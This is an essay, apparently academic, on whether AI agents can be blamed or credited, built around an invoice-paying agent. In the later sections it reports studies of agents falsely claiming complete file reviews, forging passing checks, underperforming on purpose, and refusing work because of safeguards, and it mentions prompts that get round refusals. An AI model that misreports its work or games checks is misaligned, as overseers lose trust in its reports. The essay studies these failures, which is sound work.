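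Altehenger and colleagues apply the account to machines by comparing a human taxi driver with a self-driving taxi. Travis, the human, cares only about profit. One night he finds a man lying in a narrow lane. Travis can't drive round him, turning back would take too long and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, the self-driving taxi, has the same goal and does the same thing in the same situation. If Travis's indifference makes him blameworthy, Tesber is blameworthy too, unless "indifference" is only a metaphor when people apply it to a machine.

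Whether it is a metaphor to say that Tesber desires profit depends on what a desire is. If a desire is a disposition to do whatever seems likely to bring something about, Tesber has a desire for profit. It also has one if a desire is a state whose function is to cause such behaviour, since design or learning can give a state that function. Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold that to desire something is to have a learning system that treats signs of it as a reward, and Altehenger and colleagues imagine Tesber with such a system. The answer is unclear only if desires are dispositions to have feelings, because nobody knows which physical or functional properties feelings require.

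A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use, and the developer keeps the program that gave out rewards during training. If the invoice agent works this way, it has no reward system, so Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory oddly implies that it has no intrinsic desires. On the simpler theory that desires are dispositions, it would still desire an empty queue.

The lack of the desire also has to explain the act. Crops can fail because the rain did not come, but it would be absurd to say they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to Earth, even if eternal life would have saved them. Only the rain was a realistic possibility. Altehenger and colleagues argue that a Tesber with a desire to avoid killing people was also a realistic possibility, because its programmers could easily have given it that desire. They contrast the Tesber with a dog or a toddler, whose biology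 rules out such sophisticated desires.

They claim only that Tesber is blameworthy in the sense of attributability. Blaming an agent in this sense means thinking badly of it and disapproving of what it did. It doesn't require anger or imply that the agent deserves punishment. Some philosophers would still object that Tesber's indifference came from its programmers, and that this should affect how blameworthy it is.

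The best-known human case of the same worry is JoJo, from Wolf's *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987). JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who gives him a special education and keeps him at his side. He grows up to share his father's values, and as an adult he sends people to prison or the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he reflects on his desires he is entirely happy with them. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible, given how he grew up.

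There are at least two ways to explain that doubt. JoJo might be excused because somebody else gave him his values, or because his upbringing left him unable to see that they are wrong. Wolf chose the second explanation. She argued that nobody creates their own deepest self, so JoJo can't be excused on the grounds that he did not create his. For AI systems, however, the most discussed argument is about where the values came from.

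### The argument from engineered aims

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually argue that responsibility requires some capacity, such as consciousness or emotion, that robots lack. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) notes a weakness in this argument, which is that engineers can reply that they will build the capacity into the next generation. The paper therefore assumes that the engineers succeed, and argues that even robots that are conscious, have emotions and can reflect critically on their own values might not be responsible, because of how they came to have those capacities.

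The main idea comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but after years of reflection she values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean tries to persuade Beth to be like Ann. When that fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to erase Beth's competing values and install Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it as much and, on reflection, approves of her life in the same way. Mele says that Ann is autonomous, or self-governing, and Beth is not. Since the two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, the difference must lie in their histories.

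Hakli and Mäkelä's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an act only if the values and preferences behind it are authentically the agent's own.
2. A value is not authentically the agent's own if it is compelled and the agent did not arrange the compulsion.
3. Other people engineered an AI system's basic values, and the system cannot get rid of them, so they are compelled.
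4. An AI system is therefore not responsible for acts that are rooted in those values.

A value is "compelled", in the technical sense used here, only if the agent can't shed it because her own psychological make-up prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions in which she could remove it or greatly weaken it. A compelled value need not feel like a craving or an obsession, and Beth is perfectly content. The clause about arranging the compulsion is presumably for people who bind themselves on purpose, such as a smoker who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes.

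A value can be compelled even if it didn't replace an earlier one. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with values it can't shed. The devil didn't override the agent's control over its own mind, because the agent didn't exist yet, but Mele still counts the values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in this position.

They also think that machine learning makes no difference. A robot that learns may surprise its designers, but they must first give it an objective, such as a reward function to maximize, and that objective shapes whatever it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary, but after years of killing begins to doubt those values and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether this story, which is believable about a man, could also be told about a robot.

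They describe their conclusion as a diagnosis of why people feel that robots are not responsible, and admit that this feeling is weak evidence. They repeated the argument three years later in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

Altehenger and colleagues, like Hakli and Mäkelä, start from the fact that a programmer could have given the machine other values. Altehenger and colleagues argue from this that the missing desire really explains what Tesber did, and so Tesber is blameworthy, while Hakli and Mäkelä argue that Tesber's values are not its own. Both conclusions can be true if attributability requires less than the responsibility Hakli and Mäkelä have in mind. Otherwise, the choice between them depends on whether an agent's history matters at all.

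### Whether history matters

Many philosophers deny that getting one's aims from others removes responsibility for acting on them. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen 2023) collects their replies to cases like Beth's. Harry Frankfurt held that a person is responsible for an act if he identifies with the desires that led to it, however he came to do so: "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." Gary Watson could not see why control by another person should undermine freedom if control by the natural world does not. He also suspected that these histories look so damaging only because the stories include so little about the agent who results.

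These theories imply that a robot could be responsible for its actions even if engineers gave it its values. Its actions would need the right relationship to its deeper values, and engineers could in principle build that. But the theories also imply that Beth is as responsible for her new life as Ann is for hers, which many people find hard to accept.

Beth might be a poor guide to machines, though, because she had values of her own before the brainwashers destroyed them. Derk Pereboom's examples about a man named Plum, who murders White, separate the destruction of values from outside control. In one, neuroscientists manipulate Plum as an adult. In another, they program him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, which later leads him to the murder. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible in either case, since it seems arbitrary for responsibility to depend on how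 long before the murder the neuroscientists intervened. John Martin Fischer agrees about the first case, because the neuroscientists displaced Plum's own way of reasoning, but he thinks Plum is responsible in the second, because he never had any other way of reasoning.

In Mele's own example of design from the beginning, a being named Diana assembles a zygote that grows into a man named Ernie. She knows the laws of nature and the state of the whole universe, and she designs the zygote so that Ernie will bring about a particular event thirty years later. Ernie becomes an ideally self-controlled person who deliberates rationally and does exactly what Diana planned. Many people feel that Ernie is not responsible. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, which applies the case to developers of neural networks, focuses more on the accompanying feeling that Diana is to blame. But Mele says that compatibilists,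 who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes settle everything they do, should accept that Ernie is free and responsible. In his view, they should see no significant difference between Ernie's zygote and a normal one in a universe where earlier causes settle everything.

This is awkward for Hakli and Mäkelä, who rely on Mele's theory. The cases of Ernie and the devil's creature might be reconcilable, since Mele stipulates that the creature cannot shed its values but does not say this about Ernie. Whether an agent can shed the values it was given would then matter much more than the fact that somebody designed it.

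Training a language model can resemble either kind of example. Betley and colleagues trained a finished model on insecure code, which replaced its settled pattern of conduct with a much worse one. This is like what the brainwashers did to Beth, if a model can have values of its own to replace. A developer that builds an invoice agent from the beginning is more like Diana, except that the developer can't foresee what the agent will do. Someone who agrees with Fischer could therefore excuse Betley and colleagues' model but not the invoice agent.

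Anthropic comes close to Frankfurt's position in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and hopes that this training is compatible with Claude's choices being its own. It points out that everyone's character comes from somewhere, and hopes that Claude can at least have the kind of freedom that comes from acting coherently, rationally, and in ways it endorses.

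Anthropic also admits that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so it doesn't treat the endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The same difficulty applies to whether the values are Claude's own. Beth endorses her values too, because the brainwashers made sure she would. On Frankfurt's view this is no objection, but anyone who thinks Beth's endorsement is irrelevant would need a reason to treat Claude's differently.

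### Genes, upbringing and design

The usual objection to Hakli and Mäkelä is that their argument would excuse everybody, since people don't choose their genes or their parents, and their deepest values come largely from both. Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate this. They accept that outside causes may determine a person's character, but say that only certain kinds of determination undermine autonomy. They think engineering is one of those kinds because it is closer to brainwashing than to growing up.

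Gudmunsen objects that this doesn't answer the critics. Frankfurt and Fischer already agree that a person can be responsible in a world where everything has a cause. They want to know why engineering is a worse kind of cause than genes and upbringing, which Hakli and Mäkelä do not explain.

Gudmunsen tries to supply the missing difference with an idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. An act may have many causes, but usually one is its causal source, the cause whose presence or absence most reliably matches that of the act. If you decide to go home and go, the source is normally your decision, because you would have stayed if you had decided to stay. But if a kidnapper was going to take you home whatever you decided, the source is the kidnapper. By this test, a brainwasher or a designer can be the source of what someone else does, whereas parents and teachers are usually only contributing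 causes.

As it stands, the test excuses too many people. Hannah Tierney and David Glick describe a distracted driver who hits a pothole and crashes. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is surely still responsible. Gudmunsen therefore counts only the actions of other agents, so that an agent is not responsible for an act if its causal source is something another agent did. He doesn't require the other agent to have intended the result, because accidental manipulation seems to take away just as much of a person's control as deliberate manipulation.

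This version excuses JoJo if his father's training is the source of most of what he does. It does not excuse most people, because other people's influence accounts for only some of their actions, and much of what they are comes from evolution and other forces that aren't agents. Gudmunsen concludes that design usually undermines responsibility but doesn't have to. Designers could leave the important features of a system to a random or evolutionary process, and he thinks evolution is more promising.

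By Gudmunsen's test, the agent that skips the check is probably not responsible, because it would probably have been careful if the developer had rewarded careful payments instead of a cleared queue. The agent that learned to trust familiar suppliers is a harder case. The developer chose the training data, but the misleading pattern in it was a coincidence. If the coincidence is the causal source, the agent could be responsible for an aim that nobody chose but excused for one that its developer rewarded. That seems strange and might be a reason to doubt the test. Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse the agent in both cases, because they hold that a value can be compelled even if no agent was the cause.

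Gudmunsen has since taken a more permissive view, arguing against Hakli and Mäkelä in *Designing responsible agents* (2025) that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility. Each theory places its own constraints on the designers, some much more severe than others, so how hard it is to build a responsible agent depends on which theory is correct. If Frankfurt is right, designers would have to build a system whose actions fit its deeper values. The causal test would require that the designers not be the source of what the system does, which is difficult to achieve if they want it to do a particular job, such as processing invoices.

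### Whether a model can shed its aims

In arguing that an AI system can't get rid of its basic aims, Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a robot that works to maximize its reward function. This may fairly describe a robot that keeps learning while it works, but it doesn't fit a language model whose training is finished very well. To keep their argument, they would have to say that the system can't shed its learned aim, rather than its reward function.

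In one sense, learned aims are easy to shed, since Wang and colleagues restored a misbehaving model with only a little further training. But the researchers did this, and Mele's condition concerns what an agent can do voluntarily. A clerk who notices that he is careless can write a checklist or ask a colleague to watch him. An invoice agent can't normally adjust its own numbers, but it might be able to leave itself a reminder in a file or tell the company that it needs retraining. Mele's condition depends only on whether an agent can bring about circumstances that would let it shed the value, so a request for retraining could be enough if somebody acted on it.

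The obstacle must also lie in the agent's psychology, so an aim isn't compelled just because the agent has no access to the training equipment. The deeper problem for the invoice agent is motivation. If it aims only at an empty queue, it has no reason to want a different aim. In a general-purpose model that also tends to be honest and to follow instructions, one value could give the model a reason to correct another. Something similar happened to the mercenary, who must already have cared about something besides his job.

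In some ways a machine might have more control over itself than a person. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) notes that an artificial agent might be able to delete information from its memory, which people can't choose to do directly, and so might be more responsible for its beliefs than people are for theirs. Values are probably harder to delete than stored facts, at least in a language model, because nobody can tell where a particular value is stored.

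People also have unsheddable values. Most parents could not stop caring about their children if they tried, and few chose to start. Yet a father who lies to the police to protect his son is surely responsible for the lie. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument would excuse him if being unable to shed a value were enough to make it compelled. They could reply that a value is compelled only if it also has the wrong kind of origin, but then they would again have to explain what is wrong with being engineered.

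It is unclear whether the argument extends to skill. Hakli and Mäkelä write that autonomy depends on how an agent acquired its capacities as well as its values, and that engineering makes a robot's capacities inauthentic. If so, the developer's role in training would excuse the misread decimal as much as the skipped check. But the detailed condition they take from Mele applies only to attitudes such as values and preferences, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a weakness with decimals. The agent does not value misreading them and would presumably shed the weakness if it could. The intuition is also weaker for skill. If the dean had secretly improved Beth's logic and left her values alone, we might give her less credit for her next paper, but we would hardly say that she had stopped running her own life.

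### Whether the system can respond to moral reasons

Wolf's own explanation was that JoJo cannot recognize that what he does is wrong. That excuse doesn't straightforwardly apply to a language model. It was trained on a great deal of moral argument, and if asked whether a clerk should approve invoices without looking at the records, it will probably answer no.

*Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions for responsibility to AI. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a normatively significant choice, can judge which option is better, and has control over which one it takes. The paper suggests one could argue that a language model meets all three conditions, because whenever it generates text it chooses between alternatives, can evaluate them, and produces one. This argument is weakest where it moves from judgement to control. An AI agent that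 pays invoices might correctly judge that it should check before paying, and still skip the check because the judgement has no influence on what it pays.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that this weakness is permanent in systems trained by optimization. According to Sarma, an agent governed by norms must be able to treat some things as forbidden, not just heavily penalized, and to stop before crossing such a line even when continuing has the highest expected value. Sarma argues that a system trained on human preferences can do neither, because training compresses everything that matters into a single score. If accuracy adds 100 points to the score, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma thinks that training a model to refuse harmful requests only increases the penalty for complying, and that this is why people can still find prompts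 that get round the refusals. On this view, an external block, like the company's payment system, controls an instrument without turning it into an agent.

The argument seems to prove too much. Sarma describes a language model as a system in which maximizing an objective determines every change of state. That describes the training fairly well, but the finished model does not calculate a score for each possible action and choose the highest. It assigns probabilities to possible next fragments of text, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. We can't tell from the form of the training objective whether training left anything like a fixed prohibition in the model. Natural selection also favours whatever scores best on one measure, reproduction, and it produced human beings, whom Sarma takes as the standard example of agents that can respond to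 norms.

Sarma also claims that nobody can confirm from outside that a system has the required capacity, but that systematic failures can show that it doesn't. These failures include flattering people, inventing justifications afterwards and carrying on without enough evidence, all of which people do quite often. Sarma allows that people under heavy pressure can degrade into mere optimizers, but then the same failures would have to count as lapses in people and as proof of incapacity in machines.

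Other philosophers think AI systems lack the consciousness that responsibility requires. Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Fernando Rudy-Hiller argued in *First-Person Representations and Responsible Agency in AI* (2021) that machines could in principle meet the requirements of control and knowledge, as philosophers normally understand them. The harder requirement is that an agent be aware of its actions as its own. This seems to require representing oneself as "I", and many philosophers assume that only a conscious being can do that. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open whether a machine could be responsible, because nobody has established whether that assumption is true.

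Véliz (2021) is more definite in *Moral zombies*, where she compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. In her view, a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict it, so its "values" are only items on a list with numbers attached. She considers the objection that anything that acts like a moral agent is one, and replies first that engineers might never build an algorithm that fully matches a person's moral behaviour. That reply would no longer work if they built one, so her case ultimately depends on the claim that understanding pain requires having felt it.

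The link is plausible for cruelty but less obvious for the invoice agent. That agent only had to understand that the company shouldn't pay for goods it never received, and it isn't clear what feeling that would require. Gudmunsen (2023) objects more generally that people competently decide which non-human beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious, so consciousness can't be one of the conditions they apply. This objection is strongest for easy cases such as dogs and companies. It is weaker for language models, because people disagree about whether these models are moral agents, so there is less competence to appeal to.

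Some of the disagreement is about how high the standard for being responsible should be. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* defines moral agency as requiring normative understanding and accountability, and holds that responsibility belongs to the people who design systems and delegate tasks to them. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin follows Strawson and starts from how people hold one another responsible. Gogoshin argues that because people can judge only behaviour, the standard for responsible agency is performance, which certain robots could in principle meet. Gogoshin treats moral autonomy as a higher standard that requires more than performing well, and doesn't think it is a realistic goal for robots.

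The developer may be to blame whichever standard is right. JoJo's father is wicked whether or not his son is responsible, and Deery and Nahmias allow that two agents can share responsibility when their contributions to an act are equally strong. Anthropic says in its constitution that it takes full responsibility for its actions in creating Claude, and it could consistently say so even if Claude's values turned out to be Claude's own.

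## Whether an AI system can answer for its skill

The argument from engineered aims does little to excuse the misread invoice. A more familiar excuse is that the agent did as well as it could. Philosophers call the principle behind this excuse "ought implies can". If a person can't do something, then it isn't true that she ought to have done it, and blaming her for failing would be unfair. Aristotle similarly reserves praise and blame for voluntary acts, and allows pardon, and sometimes pity, for what people do under compulsion or through ignorance.

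The excuse works best for someone who never had the ability, such as a clerk who never learned what a decimal point is and so can't read the total on the invoice. A clerk who reads ten thousand totals a year and gets one wrong is able to read totals and merely failed to this time. The agent is probably more like the experienced clerk, because a language model's output is partly random, and it might well read $1,000.00 correctly if the company gave it the same invoice again.

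People also sometimes blame a clerk for lacking skill, or for acting despite lacking it. She may have read the total carelessly, never bothered to learn how suppliers write their totals, or taken the job knowing her eyesight was too poor for it.

### Taking too little care

Blaming a clerk for carelessness presupposes that she could have paid more attention. Philosophers disagree about whether she must also have known that she should. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better, so a clerk whose mind wandered without her noticing has an excuse. Attributionists hold that people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that volitionists define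 control too narrowly, and bases it on a person's capacities instead. On such a view, the clerk could be culpable because she was capable of noticing the mistake.

The most obvious candidate for effort in a language model is the length of the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, a 2026 study, provides some evidence for this. It compared the time people took over each question with the length of the models' reasoning. The two were correlated even after controlling for question length, and the correlation was very clear for GPT-OSS-120B.

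But the length of an attempt seems to relate to failure differently in people and in models. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared the two on the same visual puzzles. People who solved a puzzle had spent about 27% longer on it than people who failed it, which fits with some of those who failed giving up early. Among the models, failed attempts were longer. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this result compares different models and can't show that any one of them does worse when it reasons for longer.

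Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, collected 25 answers to each question from eight versions of reasoning models, on four sets of difficult maths and science questions. The average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59. A model computes each fragment of text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction after each layer. Chen and colleagues proposed another measure of effort, the proportion of fragments for which the prediction settled only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Its average correlation with accuracy was 0.69.

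Both correlations probably look stronger than they would for individual answers, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and compared the groups' averages. Hard questions may also have produced both long answers and wrong ones. At the lowest reasoning setting of GPT-OSS-120B, longer answers were more accurate on three of the four sets. This agrees with the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which reports that accuracy typically rises with length at first and then falls. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found that in maze problems, length depended on how much the maze differed from the training data, not on how much computation it required.

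A short piece of reasoning isn't good evidence that a model was careless, and a long one may only show that it was stuck. Who decides how long the model reasons also matters. If the company chose the lowest reasoning setting to save money, it would be odd to accuse the model of haste.

Care may be easier to recognize in what an agent checks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models review software repairs made by other copies of themselves. One reviewer gave an incorrect one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct because it looked plausible. When told to look for bugs, the same model found that another part of the program would discard the new information, and it lowered its estimate to 25%. Across all the models, this instruction reduced the proportion of failed repairs that reviewers confidently approved from 72% to 45%.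 For the GPT model, however, it seems only to have lowered every estimate by about the same amount. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad repairs, although that difference could be due to chance.

Cases like the one-line repair are the closest thing here to negligence, because the model was able to find the mistake and didn't look for it. If the invoice agent reads the total correctly whenever somebody tells it to look for errors, on a view like Rudy's it had the relevant capacity and failed to use it. A volitionist would still excuse the agent, unless something in its reasoning showed it had recognized the need for a second look. An attributionist would ask why it read the total only once. If training had rewarded speed, the misread invoice would have the same origin as the skipped check, and would be partly a failure of aim.

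Agents often rely on their surroundings to catch their mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents missed their own error when reasoning in 76% of cases, yet completed 72% of the tasks because a failing test or an error message alerted them. The invoice agent gets no such warning, since a bank will process a $10,000 payment the same way as a $1,000 one.

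### Failing to learn

If a doctor harms a patient because she has not kept up with her field, her ignorance does not excuse her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls this responsibility derivative. The doctor met the conditions for responsibility earlier, when she could have read the journals, but not when she treated the patient, and philosophers "trace" her responsibility back to that earlier time.

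It is hard to find an earlier time when a trained model could have chosen to learn a skill it lacks. The developer chose the data, the tasks and the rewards, and decided when to stop training. The model's own attempts affected what it learned, but it never turned down a chance to study decimals, for example. People don't choose their primary schools either, but we start to blame them for ignorance once they can recognize what they don't know and do something about it.

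An agent can do a little of this after training by using what has already happened in the same job. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model could accept or decline each contract, and it could see all its earlier results. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could fulfill about half of them.

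Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most of the early contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost nothing. The models that improved mainly learned to decline more often, and became only slightly better at telling which contracts to decline. All the models kept overestimating their chances. Extended reasoning might have helped, but the researchers had switched it off.

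If the company told its agent about the decimal error and kept a note of it where the agent would see it, a second misreading would look more like a failure to learn. But GPT-4.1 may have been unable to learn from its losses, and that inability would also have come from training. A person's failure to learn can be traced back in the same way, since some people are born quicker to learn than others, but a person usually has years to find a way around being slow to learn.

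### Accepting a task beyond one's ability

Blame might not require an earlier failure. *Tracing the Epistemic Condition* considers whether recklessness or negligence, rather than tracing, could explain culpable ignorance. The out-of-date doctor would then be at fault for treating the patient now, regardless of what she read last year. This account fits AI systems better because it doesn't require them to have had control over their training. It does assume that a system can tell roughly what it is unable to do, and that it can decline the task or report its doubts.

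Measurements of how well AI systems judge their own abilities are mostly discouraging. Kaddour and colleagues gave coding agents 100 difficult software repairs and asked at several stages for the percentage chance of success. A separate copy of the same model made the final estimate after seeing the finished repair.

| Model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the repair | Actual success |
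|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 27 |

Doubt grew during the work almost as much on the repairs that succeeded as on those that failed, so it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. More recent models also predict their own success poorly. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks, and all of them were overconfident on both. On one set, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

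*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two things such tests can measure. Calibration is whether a model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Sensitivity is whether its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong. A model can have one without the other, and both vary with the task. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave sensible confidence ratings in one test, but in another it rated its confidence at 95% or higher for all twelve of its factual answers, right or wrong.

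The invoice agent could be well calibrated if it knew that it misreads one total in five hundred. It could tell the company, which could have somebody check a sample. To stop this particular payment, though, the agent would have to notice that this total was doubtful, which requires sensitivity. Barkan and colleagues found that most models do better than chance at predicting which programming tasks they can do, so those models have some sensitivity.

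When models judge whether they can answer a question, they seem to draw on knowledge of what is difficult for language models in general, which may not include knowledge of themselves in particular. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six sets. When one model said yes and another said no, the confident one was barely more likely to do better, after adjusting for overall ability. A model's confidence predicted another model's performance about as well as it predicted its own.

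That would probably be enough to justify some blame. A clerk who knows that everyone in her office misreads faded totals has good reason to ask for help with one, even if she doesn't know whether she is worse at reading them than her colleagues. Some of the reasoning models also found a better method than guessing. They worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it. Moran and Whiting excluded this from their definition of self-knowledge, but it would work well for an invoice agent.

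Whether an agent can decline work depends partly on what the company allows. Barkan and colleagues' models could turn down contracts because the experiment offered that choice, and their decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates. An agent that has to approve or reject every invoice, and can't pass any to a person, can hardly be at fault for taking on the work. Models sometimes refuse work when they haven't been offered the choice, but not necessarily because they lack competence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five reviews because its security safeguards blocked them.

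### When a lack of skill becomes a failure of aim

Smyth and colleagues mainly studied whether agents report honestly how much of a job they have done. The agents had to review every file in a collection, which might contain a software team's plans, mathematical proofs or computer code. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread.

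Agents claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The researchers had planted errors in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The agent may have left files unread for lack of skill, but claiming to have read them looks more like a failure of aim, because it had access throughout to a record of what it had opened. Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training may have rewarded convincing reports because the graders couldn't tell them from honest ones. Or the models may always have done the work they reported during training, so nothing taught them the difference between finishing a job and claiming to have finished it. Either way, the models would have learned to aim at appearing to have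 finished. The researchers didn't test these explanations, but OpenAI has blamed its graders for similar false claims by its earlier model o3.

The agents may still have just been bad at keeping track. If so, they should sometimes have made the opposite mistake and reported skipping a file they had read. Smyth and colleagues put every run that covered all the files into a single category, so their results don't show how often this happens. They also designed the tasks to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so their percentages shouldn't be taken as typical of agents' work.

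Difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents announced they had finished after very little exploration. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models tasks they had been blocked from completing, and found far fewer false claims when the models had to follow a structured rule for reporting evidence. The models evidently had most of the ability needed to report honestly. But the rule might have helped them organize the evidence as well as changing what they were trying to do.

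An agent can also hide a failure by faking evidence of success. *Locating Hidden Failures* describes agents that simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic test would expose the deception. In the most extreme case, a model performs badly on purpose, for example so that people underestimate what it can do.

Aristotle remarks that willing error is better than unwilling error in a craft but worse in matters of virtue. The distinction helps to separate these cases. An agent that misreads a decimal and reports that it was unsure has failed only in skill. If it notices the mistake and conceals it, the misreading is still unwilling, but the concealment is willing. A model that fails on purpose may have no defect in its skill. Any blame for the concealment or the deliberate failure would concern the agent's aims, so the developer's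 part in producing those aims becomes relevant again.

### Credit for success

The invoice agent will presumably get most payments right, and it might catch a forgery that an experienced clerk would miss. It isn't obvious that anyone deserves credit for this. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues discuss this problem for people who use AI to produce text and images. Their main argument, which co-author John Danaher quotes on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2023), is that a person can deserve blame for a bad outcome merely because she was reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for a good one she must put in effort, show talent or make some sacrifice.

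People who use AI can easily meet the condition for blame without meeting the condition for credit. A clerk who approves an AI agent's payments without looking at them is to blame if one is wrong, but she has done nothing impressive if they are all correct. Julian Koplin told the University of Oxford (2023) that people should be accountable for the accuracy of the AI-generated text they use.

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) had already argued that automation threatens the meaning of people's work by taking away opportunities for achievement. An achievement gap, the counterpart of a responsibility gap, occurs when nobody can properly claim credit for a good result. A reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, accepts that automation could make work less meaningful but argues that the idea of an achievement gap rests on several conceptual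 ambiguities. A clerk who no longer reads totals might also achieve something else, such as better prices from suppliers.

The gap would be smaller if the agent itself could earn the credit. The best argument against this is that the agent's successes and failures have the same source. The training that left it weak at decimals also made it good at reading badly scanned pages. Someone who excuses the agent for the misread total because the developer was responsible for its abilities can't then praise the agent for catching the forgery. The agent's effort doesn't earn it credit either. People earn credit for effort largely because effort is a burden to them, and there is little reason to think that longer reasoning is a burden to a model, although the company does pay for it.

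On the other side, "ought implies can" protects people only from blame. It would be strange to say that someone deserves praise for a good act only if she was able to do a bad one. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also count talent towards credit, and nobody chooses to be talented. People admire a singer with perfect pitch and don't blame everyone else for lacking it. The agent that catches the forgery has shown an exceptional ability, and it is hard to see why the ability's origin in training should matter more than the singer's genes.

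This second argument seems right about admiration, but the opposite of admiration is a low opinion, which is less than blame. The company can call its agent an excellent reader of bad scans and a poor reader of decimals without holding it accountable for either. Gratitude and reward are closer counterparts of blame, and the singer doesn't earn those by having perfect pitch, though she might by staying late to help a nervous beginner. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is perhaps the review in which it admits that some files went unread. If the false claims in Smyth and colleagues' experiment expressed an aim for which the agents were to blame, it would be hard to deny some credit to the agents that made honest ones.

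## Where comparisons with people break down

When a clerk pays a false invoice, her employer assumes that one person made the payment and that she will be the same person next week. The employer also assumes that if she can handle difficult accounts, she can probably handle easy ones, that her mistake is little evidence of whether the clerk at the next desk has made the same one, and that she wants to keep her job. None of these assumptions is safe with an AI agent, and each tends to fail differently for the agent's aims than for its skill.

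### Which thing made the payment

Suppose the company runs a thousand copies of its invoice agent at once, and one copy skips the check and sends the money. The company could blame the model, which all the copies share. It could blame the instance, which is the one running copy that made the payment. Or it could blame the character that copy was instructed to play, such as a brisk accounts assistant.

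The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to a virtual entity that belongs to one thread of conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his reasons for rejecting two alternatives, the model and the hardware. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. He rejects the hardware because a provider may process successive steps of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on many conversations at once.

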